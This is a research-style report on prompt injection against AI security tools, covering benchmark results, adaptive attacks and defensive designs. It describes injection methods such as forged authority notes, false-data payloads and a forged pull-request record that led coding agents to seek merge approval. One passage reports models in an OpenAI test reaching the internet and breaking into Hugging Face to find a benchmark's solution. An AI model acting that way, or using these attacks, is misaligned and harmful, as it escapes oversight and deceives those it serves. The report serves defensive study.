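Some training examples contain conflicting instructions, such as a web page that tells the model to do something the user never asked for. The developers reward the model for answering as if the conflicting instruction weren't there. Other examples contain lower-ranking instructions that agree with the task, which the model should follow. Without these examples, the model might learn to reject anything that looks like an instruction, including the steps of a repair guide the user asked it to apply.

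This produces a strong tendency that, unlike a list of phrases, can carry over to new wording. It probably explains much of why direct overrides failed in recent log studies. But the ranking applies only to instructions. An injected claim that an engineer approved a debugging tool is not an instruction, so it doesn't conflict with anything the operator has said.

The supply of good examples limits this kind of training, and developers have begun to automate it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models through self-play, in which a system improves by competing against AI opponents instead of learning only from human examples. OpenAI uses it to find weaknesses and fix them before wider release. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests, so it could no longer use those tests to find what needed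 fixing.

### The developers' own figures

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Many now include injection tests, but the rates depend heavily on the task and on how many attempts the attacker gets:

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
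| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from Anthropic's February 2026 card, as reported by VentureBeat. The model was immune in one setting and highly vulnerable in another, so a resistance score applies only to the task on which it was measured. The figures also show how much attempts depend on each other. Reaching a success rate of about 79% on the graphical interface took 200 attempts, whereas eight would have been enough if each had an independent 17.8% chance of success.

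The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports figures from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. These are more reassuring because the attacker rarely succeeded even with 15 attempts.

Digital Applied (2026) also quotes the system card's 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Fable 5 in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. If 0.41% is the share of single attempts that work, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios that an attacker breaks within 200 attempts, the model resisted the attacks in more than 99% of scenarios. Buyers comparing system cards need to know which of these rates each company reports.

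GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones in the October 2026 tests, according to OpenAI figures reported by Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The failure rate was therefore nearly 300 times as high for indirect injection, the kind that matters most to security tools. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the previous generation.

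### The newest models compared

Companies use different tests, so their system cards can't show which company's model is safest. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from a company that sells AI security services, applies one test to models from many developers, including Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4. PromptArmor took realistic office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds, and added payloads based on real attacks. The leaderboard lists five tries per test:

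| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | 4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 6.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.1% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 51.4% | 7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | 4.0 |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and it may do better. The gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 is too large to be due to chance, but the gaps between neighbours in the top five could be.

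The larger gap is between the leading models and the rest. A security team that can't send its logs to an outside company may run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines. About four to five times as many attacks succeeded against models of that kind, such as GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as against Fable 5.2. The team would keep its data confidential, but its tools would be considerably more vulnerable to injection.

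PromptArmor has a commercial reason to publish high attack success rates, and it promotes the benchmark as having the highest rates against leading models. The models' developers have reason to publish low ones.

### One model, five results

Claude Opus 5 shows how far the choice of test can change the answer:

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Size | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Browser tasks in Anthropic's system card | 129 scenarios | 0% |
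| Claude Code in auto-mode, tested by Trajectory Labs for Anthropic | 72 scenarios, ten runs each | 0% |
| Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| FrontierBreach office tasks | Five tries per test | 10.0% |
| Rehberger's attack on Claude Code in auto-mode | Three versions, five runs each | 60–80% |

The second and last rows concern the same product in the same mode. Rehberger (writing as wunderwuzzi, 2026) designed the attack in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* to test whether the commissioned result would hold up. Anthropic had credited that result to the model's training, checks on the input and a classifier that judges the agent's intentions. The question became more important in mid-August, when auto mode became the default in Claude Code.

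The two results are consistent with each other. If every run were independent, zero successes in 720 runs would rule out a true success rate above about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario have a lot in common, and with only 72 separate scenarios the limit is closer to 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those tested, and Rehberger's attack was of a different kind. Its high success rate in 15 runs is not an estimate of how often a typical attack would work, but it shows that at least one effective attack existed, which is all an attacker needs.

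### How far the tests resemble security work

Most of these tests involve browsing, writing code, operating a graphical interface or doing office work. The coding tests are reasonably close to code review, and the browser tests are reasonably close to scanning suspicious web pages. Reading logs and triaging alerts differ from all of these tasks.

FrontierBreach counts an attack as successful if it leads to a serious action such as stealing data or installing ransomware, which a model can often recognise as harmful. An attacker who targets a triage assistant, by contrast, may want only the word "benign" or a summary with one fact missing, both of which the assistant routinely writes for legitimate reasons.

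An injected command is also harder to spot in an error log than in a bond portfolio, because error messages from real software often include recommended repairs. And security staff ask the model to examine hostile text, so it can't avoid the payload by ignoring anything odd.

Canale's triage experiment is the closest available test of a current model on security work. In it, invented stories got Gemini 4 to close four of 24 attacks. Even the low end of the plausible range for that result, about 7%, is well above Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% in FrontierBreach. A team choosing a model for triage should use system cards to rule out weak models, then test the rest on its own alerts with believable invented stories added.

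### Attackers who adapt

Defences tend to look much better in the papers that introduce them than in later tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others meant to stop users from making a model break its own rules. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

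The 12 defences included ones based on prompts, filters and training. Spotlighting was one of those that failed. Shah cites an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defences tested.

The original papers had mostly tested their defences against a fixed list of payloads, or against weak automated attacks that were not adapted to the defence. A low attack success rate in such tests shows only that the defence stops known attacks, and this applies to the perfect score of CAI's four-layer defence.

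An adaptive test is harsher than most real attacks. The researchers knew how each defence worked and could attack it repeatedly, which an outside attacker can do only on a copy of the product. Most of the 12 defences were also research prototypes rather than the layered systems that large companies run in 2026. Rehberger's result suggests that layered systems are harder to beat on average, but that a skilled person can still beat them.

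### Is training closing the gap?

The case for better training rests on how quickly models have improved. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In FrontierBreach, attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol about four times as often as on GPT-6 Astra, although Astra may also benefit from being a different grade of model. Grok's rate fell from 91.4% in version 4.5 to 33.3% in version 4.7. Automated attackers such as GPT-Red could help models keep improving, because they can search far more widely than a human team and every weakness they find can become a training example.

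Better models aren't automatically more resistant, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse in FrontierBreach than Kimi K3, at 50.0% compared with 31.4%, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the same rate as Opus 5. Progress was uneven even in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety, but reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark.

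David C argues that a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data, so training can make it less likely to confuse the two but can't rule it out. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Developers can train only on attacks that they devise or their automated attackers generate, and no finite test can show that no other attack would work.

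That argument does not rule out attack success rates so low that few attackers would bother. Training may achieve such rates for a personal assistant that reads a few web pages a day. But security tools face attackers who are paid to keep trying and who choose the payload after the developers have finished training.

Training models to rank instructions doesn't protect them against false statements, but teaching them to check a claim before relying on it could help.

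## Which designs limit the damage when an injection succeeds?

The most effective designs keep an attacker's text away from the part of the system that acts. One replaces the text with neutral labels, and it stopped every attack in its developers' test. Another splits the work between two models. Its strictest version also stopped every attack in one test, but it completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks. Neither design guarantees a correct verdict in security work, where the tool often has to read the attacker's text to judge it, so a team also has to limit the damage a wrong verdict can cause.

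### Replacing outsiders' text with labels

Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield to stop attacks like their own AIOpsDoom. It takes advantage of the fact that an agent looking for the cause of a fault rarely needs the exact words a visitor typed. AIOpsShield works in three steps, the first two of which take place before the agent goes live:

1. A crawler lists the application's pages and forms, and the defenders add any it missed. Software sends a unique marker to every input, then searches all the logs, metrics and traces for that marker, including encoded copies. Outsiders can write to any field where it turns up.
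2. A language model turns each of these log entries into a template, which separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary and names each part, such as "username". Software tests the template and returns it to the model if it fails. For telemetry in a strict format, ordinary code builds the template.
3. When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield compares it with the templates and replaces whatever an outsider wrote with a label such as "User#12".

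The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still notice that one user name caused 300 errors. Engineers can still read the original telemetry.

The set-up produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel-booking application and 132 for the online shop. The team then repeated its attacks, and none succeeded. The attacks were not adapted to the defence, but rewording a payload would help little because the agent never receives its text. An attacker would have to find a field that no template covers, or write text that a template fails to match. To make such text harder to write, the team builds each template from examples filled with random characters, and recommends that a person check the results.

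The labels had little effect on the agent's ordinary fault-finding. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and in 17 with it. However, the agent failed five of the 12 tasks every time in both conditions, so the labels couldn't have lowered its score on those tasks. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review, cites the defence as one that doesn't hurt normal performance, but this test is too small to establish that.

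### Where the labels fail

The set-up can miss a field, because some errors occur only in rare conditions that the test requests never create. A software update can also add a new log message later, so defenders need to repeat the set-up whenever the application changes. They have an advantage in finding these fields because, unlike most attackers, they can read the application's source code. Some telemetry has too little structure for a template, and AIOpsShield doesn't cover other routes to the agent, such as a malicious tool.

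Removing the attacker's text creates a bigger problem for security teams, because that text is often the evidence. In the retailer example from the start of this report, AIOpsShield would remove the forged note in the user agent field, but also the fragment of database code in the search field. The assistant could report that the firewall had blocked something, but not what it had blocked. With a phishing email or a malicious script, almost nothing would be left to analyse.

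A partial remedy is to have conventional software examine the original text and pass a description to the model. The model would then receive a report that the search field matched a rule for SQL injection, and could combine this with trusted information about the server. But it couldn't recognise new kinds of attack that no rule describes, and recognising them is one reason to use a language model. Pasquini and colleagues didn't measure how much less useful this would make a triage assistant.

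### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

If a model has to read hostile text, its designers can at least deny it any means of acting. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose a rule for this. Once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful effects. They describe six designs that follow the rule to different degrees. The table applies four of them to security work:

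| Design | Example in a security tool | What an injection can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of steps before reading any logs | The content that passes between steps, such as the text of a report |
| Separate readers | A model without tools reads each alert on its own and returns a label | The label on that one alert |
| Two models | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads the logs but has no tools | The values that the reading model returns |
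| Program, then execute | The planning model writes a program, which then runs on the logs | The values that the program handles |

In the two-model design, the planning model never receives the reading model's output. It refers to that output by a name, such as REPORT, and writes an instruction to send REPORT to the analyst. An ordinary program then replaces the name with the content. Hostile text in the report therefore can't change the planning model's next decision.

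Separate readers would stop a payload in one alert from affecting the verdict on another. They would also defeat payloads that an attacker has split across several entries, because no model would see all the pieces. But the evidence of a real intrusion may also be spread across several entries, and separate readers couldn't connect it.

CaMeL, the best-known system of this kind, uses two models. *SPA* (2026) explains that the planning model turns the user's request into code before any untrusted data arrives, and that the reading model cannot change that code. CaMeL can also track where each value came from, so a policy could forbid the agent to send a report to an address found in an outsider's email.

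In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the reading model pass slightly more information to the planning model. It can pass on numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can contain a command. In their bug-fixing agent, the reading model processes the error report and passes on the numbers of the suspect files and lines, along with a category of bug. A false report like the ones Tenet sent through Sentry could still direct such an agent to the wrong file, but couldn't give it a command to run. No injection succeeded in their three case studies, which covered bug fixing, shopping and scheduling.

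### What separation costs

Separated designs complete fewer tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares results on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks. With no attack under way, a GPT-4o agent completed 83.0% of the tasks without a defence and 53.6% with CaMeL. The CaMeL figure comes from separate tests by its developers, so the gap is approximate.

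A newer test on GPT-5.2 found a larger cost, and also a weakness in separation itself. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, wrote payloads that contain no instructions. Each one imitates the format of the data around it, so that the model mistakes the attacker's text for something the system recorded, such as the name of an email's sender. Tenable and Nakajima broke out of their records in a similar way. Injected instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the agent with no added defence, but false data succeeded about half the time:

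| Defence | False-data attacks that worked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random characters added to field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules that limit tool calls (Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

Without tracking, CaMeL's separation let 25.0% of the attacks through. The payloads misled the reading model into returning false values, which the planning model then used. With tracking, the system could refuse to use a value from an untrusted source in a sensitive place, and none of the 108 attacks succeeded. Because there were so few attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. Somebody also has to write the policies, and Choi and colleagues expect that to be much harder in real workplaces than in a benchmark.

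Adding random characters to field names adds far less overhead. The attacker can't guess the characters, so a forged field doesn't match the real ones. In a separate test where six models read structured records, this cut the attack success rate from 31–43% to 3% or less. It didn't help much when the agent processed a whole list, because the agent counted a forged item along with the genuine ones.

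Investigations are hard to plan in advance because each step depends on what the last one found. A planning model that can't see the evidence has to provide for every possibility. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured the effect on 17 computer-use tasks. CaMeL increased the models' input text by about two thirds, but it multiplied their output text by 35, mainly because the plans were so long. Separating planning from the evidence should work better for routine responses with known steps, such as finding and removing every copy of a reported phishing email.

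It also leaves the verdict unprotected. Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that mislead a model with false information. If the reading model labels an attack harmless and the plan is to close harmless alerts, the system will close the alert without breaking any of its rules.

### Do fixed answers help?

The evidence on fixed output formats seems to conflict. The attack on Nakajima's forensic agent succeeded only 0% to 12% of the time when the agent was given a detailed request with a fixed format. In Pandey and Bhujang's labelling task, attacks that forged authority succeeded more often with fixed answers (33%) than with tags and a warning alone (15%).

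The best explanation is probably the output each payload was meant to produce. Nakajima's was meant to produce a sentence that didn't fit the required format, whereas Pandey and Bhujang's forged notes were meant to produce "benign", one of the permitted answers. A required format excludes the first kind of output but not the second, because every triage format needs a way to call an alert harmless.

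The two studies also used different models, and Nakajima's detailed request differed from the looser ones in more than its format. Pandey and Bhujang describe the permitted labels in one place as benign, suspicious and malicious, and in another as a binary choice. If the model had only two options, it couldn't express doubt by choosing "suspicious", which might explain why the rate rose.

*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) tested an extreme case, a commercial model called Jev that can't write text. The developer supplies a question and the possible answers, and Jev returns a probability for each. Common injections never changed a correct answer in 10,240 paired tests. But when the researchers used Jev's responses to refine short pieces of added text, one piece per dataset reversed the answer on 43% of documents it hadn't been designed for. When the task was to judge whether an agent had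 behaved safely, up to 30% of unsafe cases passed as safe.

Fixed answers still help because they keep links, commands and invented instructions out of the output. Software can also check some of the content. In *PocketAgents* (2026), a library of defence agents, the software rejects any report that names a machine or address missing from the telemetry the agent received. For log summaries, the check should use only the field that records the sender, because an attacker can write a false address in other fields.

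Pandey and Bhujang suggest requiring the model to cite the fields that support any "benign" verdict. An analyst or a simple program could then see when a verdict depends on something a stranger wrote.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Least privilege works only if something other than the model enforces it. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports guidance from AWS and the SANS Institute: "The model is never the control." An agent working for an employee shouldn't be able to fetch records that the employee isn't allowed to see, regardless of its prompt.

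The guidance also warns against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside in one agent. A triage agent can't avoid untrusted content, and it usually needs sensitive data too. Outside communication is therefore the capability to remove, including less obvious channels such as DNS lookups and automatic image loading. If an investigation requires a query to an outside service, a separate program can send it in a fixed form.

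For agents that make changes, *NetInjectBench* (2026), a study of agents that run computer networks, recommends treating each action as a proposal. Before a high-impact change, software checks that the company has approved it, that it concerns the right device and that it falls within a maintenance window. If a record is missing or doesn't match, the agent can collect more logs or open a ticket instead. This should stop most of the repairs that AIOpsDoom plants, since the company wouldn't have approved installing software from an attacker's server.

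Emergency responses don't have a previously approved change to follow, so a team could authorise a few reversible actions in advance, such as disconnecting an employee's laptop for an hour. It would also need a list of machines the agent may never disconnect and a limit on how many it can disconnect in a day. Without those limits, an attacker could use false evidence to make the agent shut down the company's payment system.

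The agents in *PocketAgents* can take only the actions on a written list, which limits the damage an injection can do. The study didn't test any injections, so this limit is inferred from the design. Such a list also can't prevent a false report, as Nakajima found with Velociraptor's investigator role. Closing an alert changes no settings, but a team should grant permission to do it as cautiously as permission to run a command.

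### Asking a person to approve

Approval protects a company only if the approver sees what is really happening. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this by placing a forged record in the description of a pull request that contained malicious code. The record made it look as if the agent had already read the code and found it harmless. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all accepted the forged record and asked the user for permission to merge the change. The reasoning on the screen described harmless code, so the user had no obvious reason to refuse.

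A second model doesn't necessarily give the approver better information. In the same study, a checker that looked for actions out of line with the user's request sent 14 of the 108 false-data attacks to a person, but gave the right reason for only one of the 14.

Nakajima advises reviewers to check whether a response follows the required format, whether it contains suspicious commands and whether it stays within the expected scope. These checks would help expose an agent that had started running an attacker's program. But a short, correctly formatted report of no threat would pass all three, even if an injection had produced it.

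Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, and automation bias makes this more likely. An approval system should therefore interrupt people only for actions that matter. Ordinary software, not the model, should display the exact command, the machine it affects and the original evidence, with text from outsiders clearly marked. The system should not let the action go ahead if nobody answers.

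### When the model gives no verdict

When a model refuses or otherwise fails to return a usable verdict, the security tool should record the input as "not analysed", a status separate from "harmless" and "malicious". *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026), a study of attacks on models that detect phishing sites, lists several such failures that an attacker can try to cause. A page can provoke a refusal or an error from the AI service, ask the model to answer in a format that the receiving program can't read, or set it a task so long that it reaches its limit before giving a verdict.

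One defence includes a check that rejects any output in the wrong format. A developer can also have the software mark every item "not analysed" at the start and change the status only when a complete, valid verdict arrives, so that a missing entry or a crash isn't recorded as a pass.

The next step depends on the item. A new code package can usually wait while an older scanner or a person examines it, and an alert can stay open. Email is harder because people notice delays, so a company might rely on its conventional filters and queue only the messages that those filters also flag as doubtful. The team has to settle this before an outage of the AI service leaves every item unanalysed at once.

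Automatic retries need a limit. If the software keeps querying the model until it gets a valid answer, each retry gives the attacker another chance at a false "harmless" verdict. An attacker could also provoke hundreds of refusals to overwhelm the reviewers. A sudden rise in refusals should therefore raise an alert, and the files that cause them deserve a closer look.

### Closing alerts or reordering them

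An invented example shows how the damage depends on what the model is allowed to do with its verdict. Suppose a company receives 1,000 alerts a day and an analyst needs five minutes to review each one, so reviewing them all takes about 83 hours, or more than ten full working days. Twenty of the alerts are real attacks, and each carries a payload with a 10% chance of making the model call the attack harmless. Assume the model makes no other mistakes about real attacks, and people recognise every attack they review.

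If the model closes 800 alerts, people review the other 200 in about 17 hours. On average, two of the 20 attacks will be among the closed alerts. If the payloads succeed or fail independently, the chance of missing at least one attack on a given day is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

A model that may only reorder the alerts puts the same two attacks near the bottom of the list instead:

| Arrangement | Review time per day | Attacks missed on average |
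|---|---|---|
| People review everything, without a model | 83 hours | 0 |
| The model closes 800 alerts | 17 hours | 2 |
| The model reorders, and people review everything | 83 hours | 0 |
| The model reorders, and people stop after 200 | 17 hours | 2 |

Reordering saves no time if people finish the list, but they reach 18 of the attacks in the first 17 hours instead of over all 83. If they stop after 200 alerts, they miss as many attacks as they would if the model had closed the rest. The two missed alerts stay open, though, so a later warning about the same machine might lead someone back to them. An extra hour of review covers only 12 of the remaining 800 alerts, which gives about a 3% chance of reaching one of the two attacks.

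Random checks of closed alerts are better at revealing a problem than at stopping a particular attack. Reviewing 80 of the 800 each day would take nearly seven hours and have only a 10% chance of catching any given missed attack. Over 30 days, however, the model would miss about 60 attacks and the checks would find about six, which would be enough to show the team that something was wrong.

The result depends heavily on the 10% assumption. If the payloads worked 33% of the time, like the forged notes in Pandey and Bhujang's test with fixed answers, the model would close about seven of the 20 attacks. If one attacker used the same payload in all 20, the attacks might all succeed or all fail. The average at 10% would still be two a day, but the model might close no attacks on nine days out of ten and all 20 on the other.

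The company could also let the model close an alert only when software finds a company record that explains the activity, such as an approved security test or a scheduled repair. If such records explained 500 of the harmless alerts, people would review the other 500 in about 42 hours. The payloads alone could no longer get the alert for an attack closed, but an attacker might still succeed by altering the records or striking from a machine during its scheduled repair.

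## Should defenders use these tools before the problem is solved?

Whether defenders should use a tool now depends on what it can do and what they would use instead. The case against unattended agents that read untrusted text, run commands and can reach secrets is strong, but the case against a model that ranks alerts nobody would otherwise read is much weaker. The AI Now Institute advises against both, while the US government and the leading AI companies are promoting wider use of AI in defence. The best evidence for wider use comes from finding software flaws, where the gains are large. There is little independent evidence about alert triage.

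### What the AI Now Institute's advice would rule out

The AI Now Institute published its advice with Friendly Fire, the attack in which a library's documentation led the agents reviewing it to run a hidden program. It recommends against letting any agent take in untrusted data if even one of these conditions holds:

- The agent can run arbitrary code.
- It can reach security-critical systems, including the machine it runs on, settings files and outside services.
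- An automated pipeline processes its output without cleaning it first.
- Somebody uses its output to make security-critical or safety-critical decisions.

The AI Now Institute advises against agentic AI in cyber defence generally in its summary, while its full paper addresses organisations with safety-critical operations. The institute also discourages relying on a person to approve an agent's actions under time pressure, because automation bias and constant prompts wear down attention.

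The last condition excludes the most, because informing security decisions is what most of these tools are for:

| Current use | Why the advice excludes it | What would replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that reviews outside code and runs tests | It can run arbitrary code | Conventional code scanners and human reviewers |
| Forensic agent on a compromised machine | It reads the attacker's files and has high privileges | Investigators using the same collection tools themselves |
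| Triage agent that closes alerts | Its verdict is a security decision | Fixed rules and analysts |
| Model that checks packages in a build pipeline | The pipeline acts on its verdict | Signatures and checks on behaviour |
| Assistant that summarises logs | An analyst relies on the summary | Analysts reading the logs |

The last row is debatable, since the advice concerns agents and this assistant has no tools. But a false summary misleads an analyst just as badly whether or not the model has tools. A team could still use a model to draft reports from the team's own notes, or to check code the team wrote entirely itself, though most programs contain some outside code.

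For some of this work, the realistic alternative to using a model is that nobody does it. At the volume Fuchs reported, a large organisation might leave nearly 1,500 alerts a day unread. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 125 hours, or about 16 more analysts on eight-hour shifts. When a model wrongly dismisses an alert that no one would have read, the organisation is no worse off than it would be without the model.

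That argument holds only while people keep reading the alerts they already read. If the company cuts its analysts, or lets the model close alerts they would have seen, a false all-clear can hide an attack that a person would have caught. Even without any text from an attacker, Gemini 4 dismissed 12 of the 39 detected attacks in Canale's simulation. The model was there to reduce about 33 false alarms a day, and a team with time to check those itself would probably have been safer without it.

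Better basic security can reduce the need for AI. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, Australia's Department of Home Affairs told government bodies that they could stay protected without the most advanced models. It pointed them to the Essential Eight, a government list of basic measures such as installing security updates quickly. These measures prevent many break-ins, but a team still has to investigate the remaining alerts.

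### The case for going ahead

The US government set out its position in an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 30 days to issue directives expanding federal programmes for AI-enabled defence. The order also directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced models where appropriate. A new clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

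The AI Now Institute objects that such initiatives mandate faster adoption without considering the risks. Its criticism about risks is fair, since the order doesn't mention prompt injection. But it overstates the extent to which adoption is mandatory. The order instructs federal agencies to expand programmes and doesn't require any hospital or bank to deploy an agent.

Supporters argue that attackers already use AI and that defenders can't keep up by hand. The institute calls the offensive advantage unproven, but later evidence has weakened that objection. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, described an OpenAI test that had gone beyond its intended limits. The models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were trying to solve a benchmark with their usual safeguards switched off. They exploited a previously unknown flaw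 to reach the internet, then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to find the solution.

Criminals and spies have similar tools. In *AI Agents*, Darktrace, the security company that published Cunningham (2026), describes real intrusions that used ARTEX, an open-source framework of attacking agents. In some of them, the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim.

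The UK is planning for attacks at that speed. On 7 July, the day before the AI Now Institute released its findings, the NCSC published plans for Cyber Shield, a national defence system built on AI agents. The agency's reason, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, is that attackers can now do in minutes what once took weeks. SecurityWeek reports that the NCSC asked universities, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to help.

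Fast attacks are a good reason to want fast defences. They don't make an agent that reads the attacker's text any harder to fool.

### How many flaws AI has found, and how many people have fixed

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from two programmes for finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 more organisations in June. OpenAI's Daybreak programme includes Patch the Planet, which pairs the company's models with engineers from the security company Trail of Bits to help open-source projects.

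Most of the figures come from the companies involved:

| Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|
| Over 10,000 serious flaws found in Glasswing's first weeks | Anthropic and its partners |
| 1,587 of 1,752 assessed open-source findings (90.6%) were real | Six outside security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic |
| 271 flaws found and fixed in one version of the Firefox browser | Mozilla, as reported by Anthropic |
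| A testing system built in under a day instead of several weeks | Trail of Bits, which estimated the usual time |
| Up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute | Microsoft, in Bono's trial of its own product |

The first three figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and the fourth from OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). The 90.6% is the most reassuring because outsiders did most of the checking. But the model had rated all the assessed findings as serious, and the checkers confirmed only 62.4% of them as serious.

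Fixing the flaws takes much longer than finding them. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies patch their own code faster. Customers of a related Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months into the project. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 had reached the ledger and 202 were marked as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as patched, and Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers. Among flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious.

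Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claimed accuracy, because the ledger has more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. This is weak evidence, because maintainers had another 2,096 findings that were not yet confirmed as fixed. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, criticises the company for withholding details. Anthropic says that publishing them before users install the fixes would help attackers. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot check most of the findings.

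Patch the Planet has a similar backlog. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects in the first week. A later, undated count by Trail of Bits lists 2,055 reported issues across 72 codebases. Maintainers had accepted patches for 472 of the issues (23%), and 1,376 still had no patch. The accepted patches are good evidence that the work is useful, because maintainers had to judge each change worth making.

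These results also depended on experts. OpenAI acknowledges that its models produce many false positives, and Trail of Bits engineers checked every security issue before a maintainer received it. A company that buys the model without such engineers shouldn't expect the same results.

The results also don't settle the argument about injection. In much of the work, owners scanned their own code, where an attacker has less chance to plant text than in a log or a third-party library. If a payload makes the model miss a flaw, the project is no worse off than without a scan, unless the owners treat the scan as proof of safety. But if a payload takes over the agent, the scan has caused a break-in. Neither company discusses that risk in its announcement, and none of the figures measure how many break-ins the tools prevented or caused.

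A test by Trail of Bits supports the AI Now Institute's view that sandboxes aren't enough. The company asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer often used to confine agents. The model escaped three times, the last time by finding and combining three unknown flaws. An attacker would still have to get an agent to attempt this, but a team that runs an agent on outside code has good reason to use a separate machine with no secrets on it.

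### What government agencies advise

Government guidance falls between the two positions and is not entirely consistent. The strictest is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), co-authored with agencies including CISA, the US National Security Agency and the UK's NCSC. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. It also says that a person should approve any high-impact action, and that the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions qualify. Until standards mature, it prioritises containment and the ability to undo mistakes over efficiency.

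Read literally, this is close to the AI Now Institute's position, because a SOC agent handles sensitive data and its mistakes can be serious. But the Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) recommends AI for sorting alerts, reviewing code and linking evidence during an incident. It also suggests running several response plans at once "at machine speed", with people overseeing high-impact decisions. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the UK, Canadian, New Zealand and Australian agencies as co-authors of the August edition, but no US agency.

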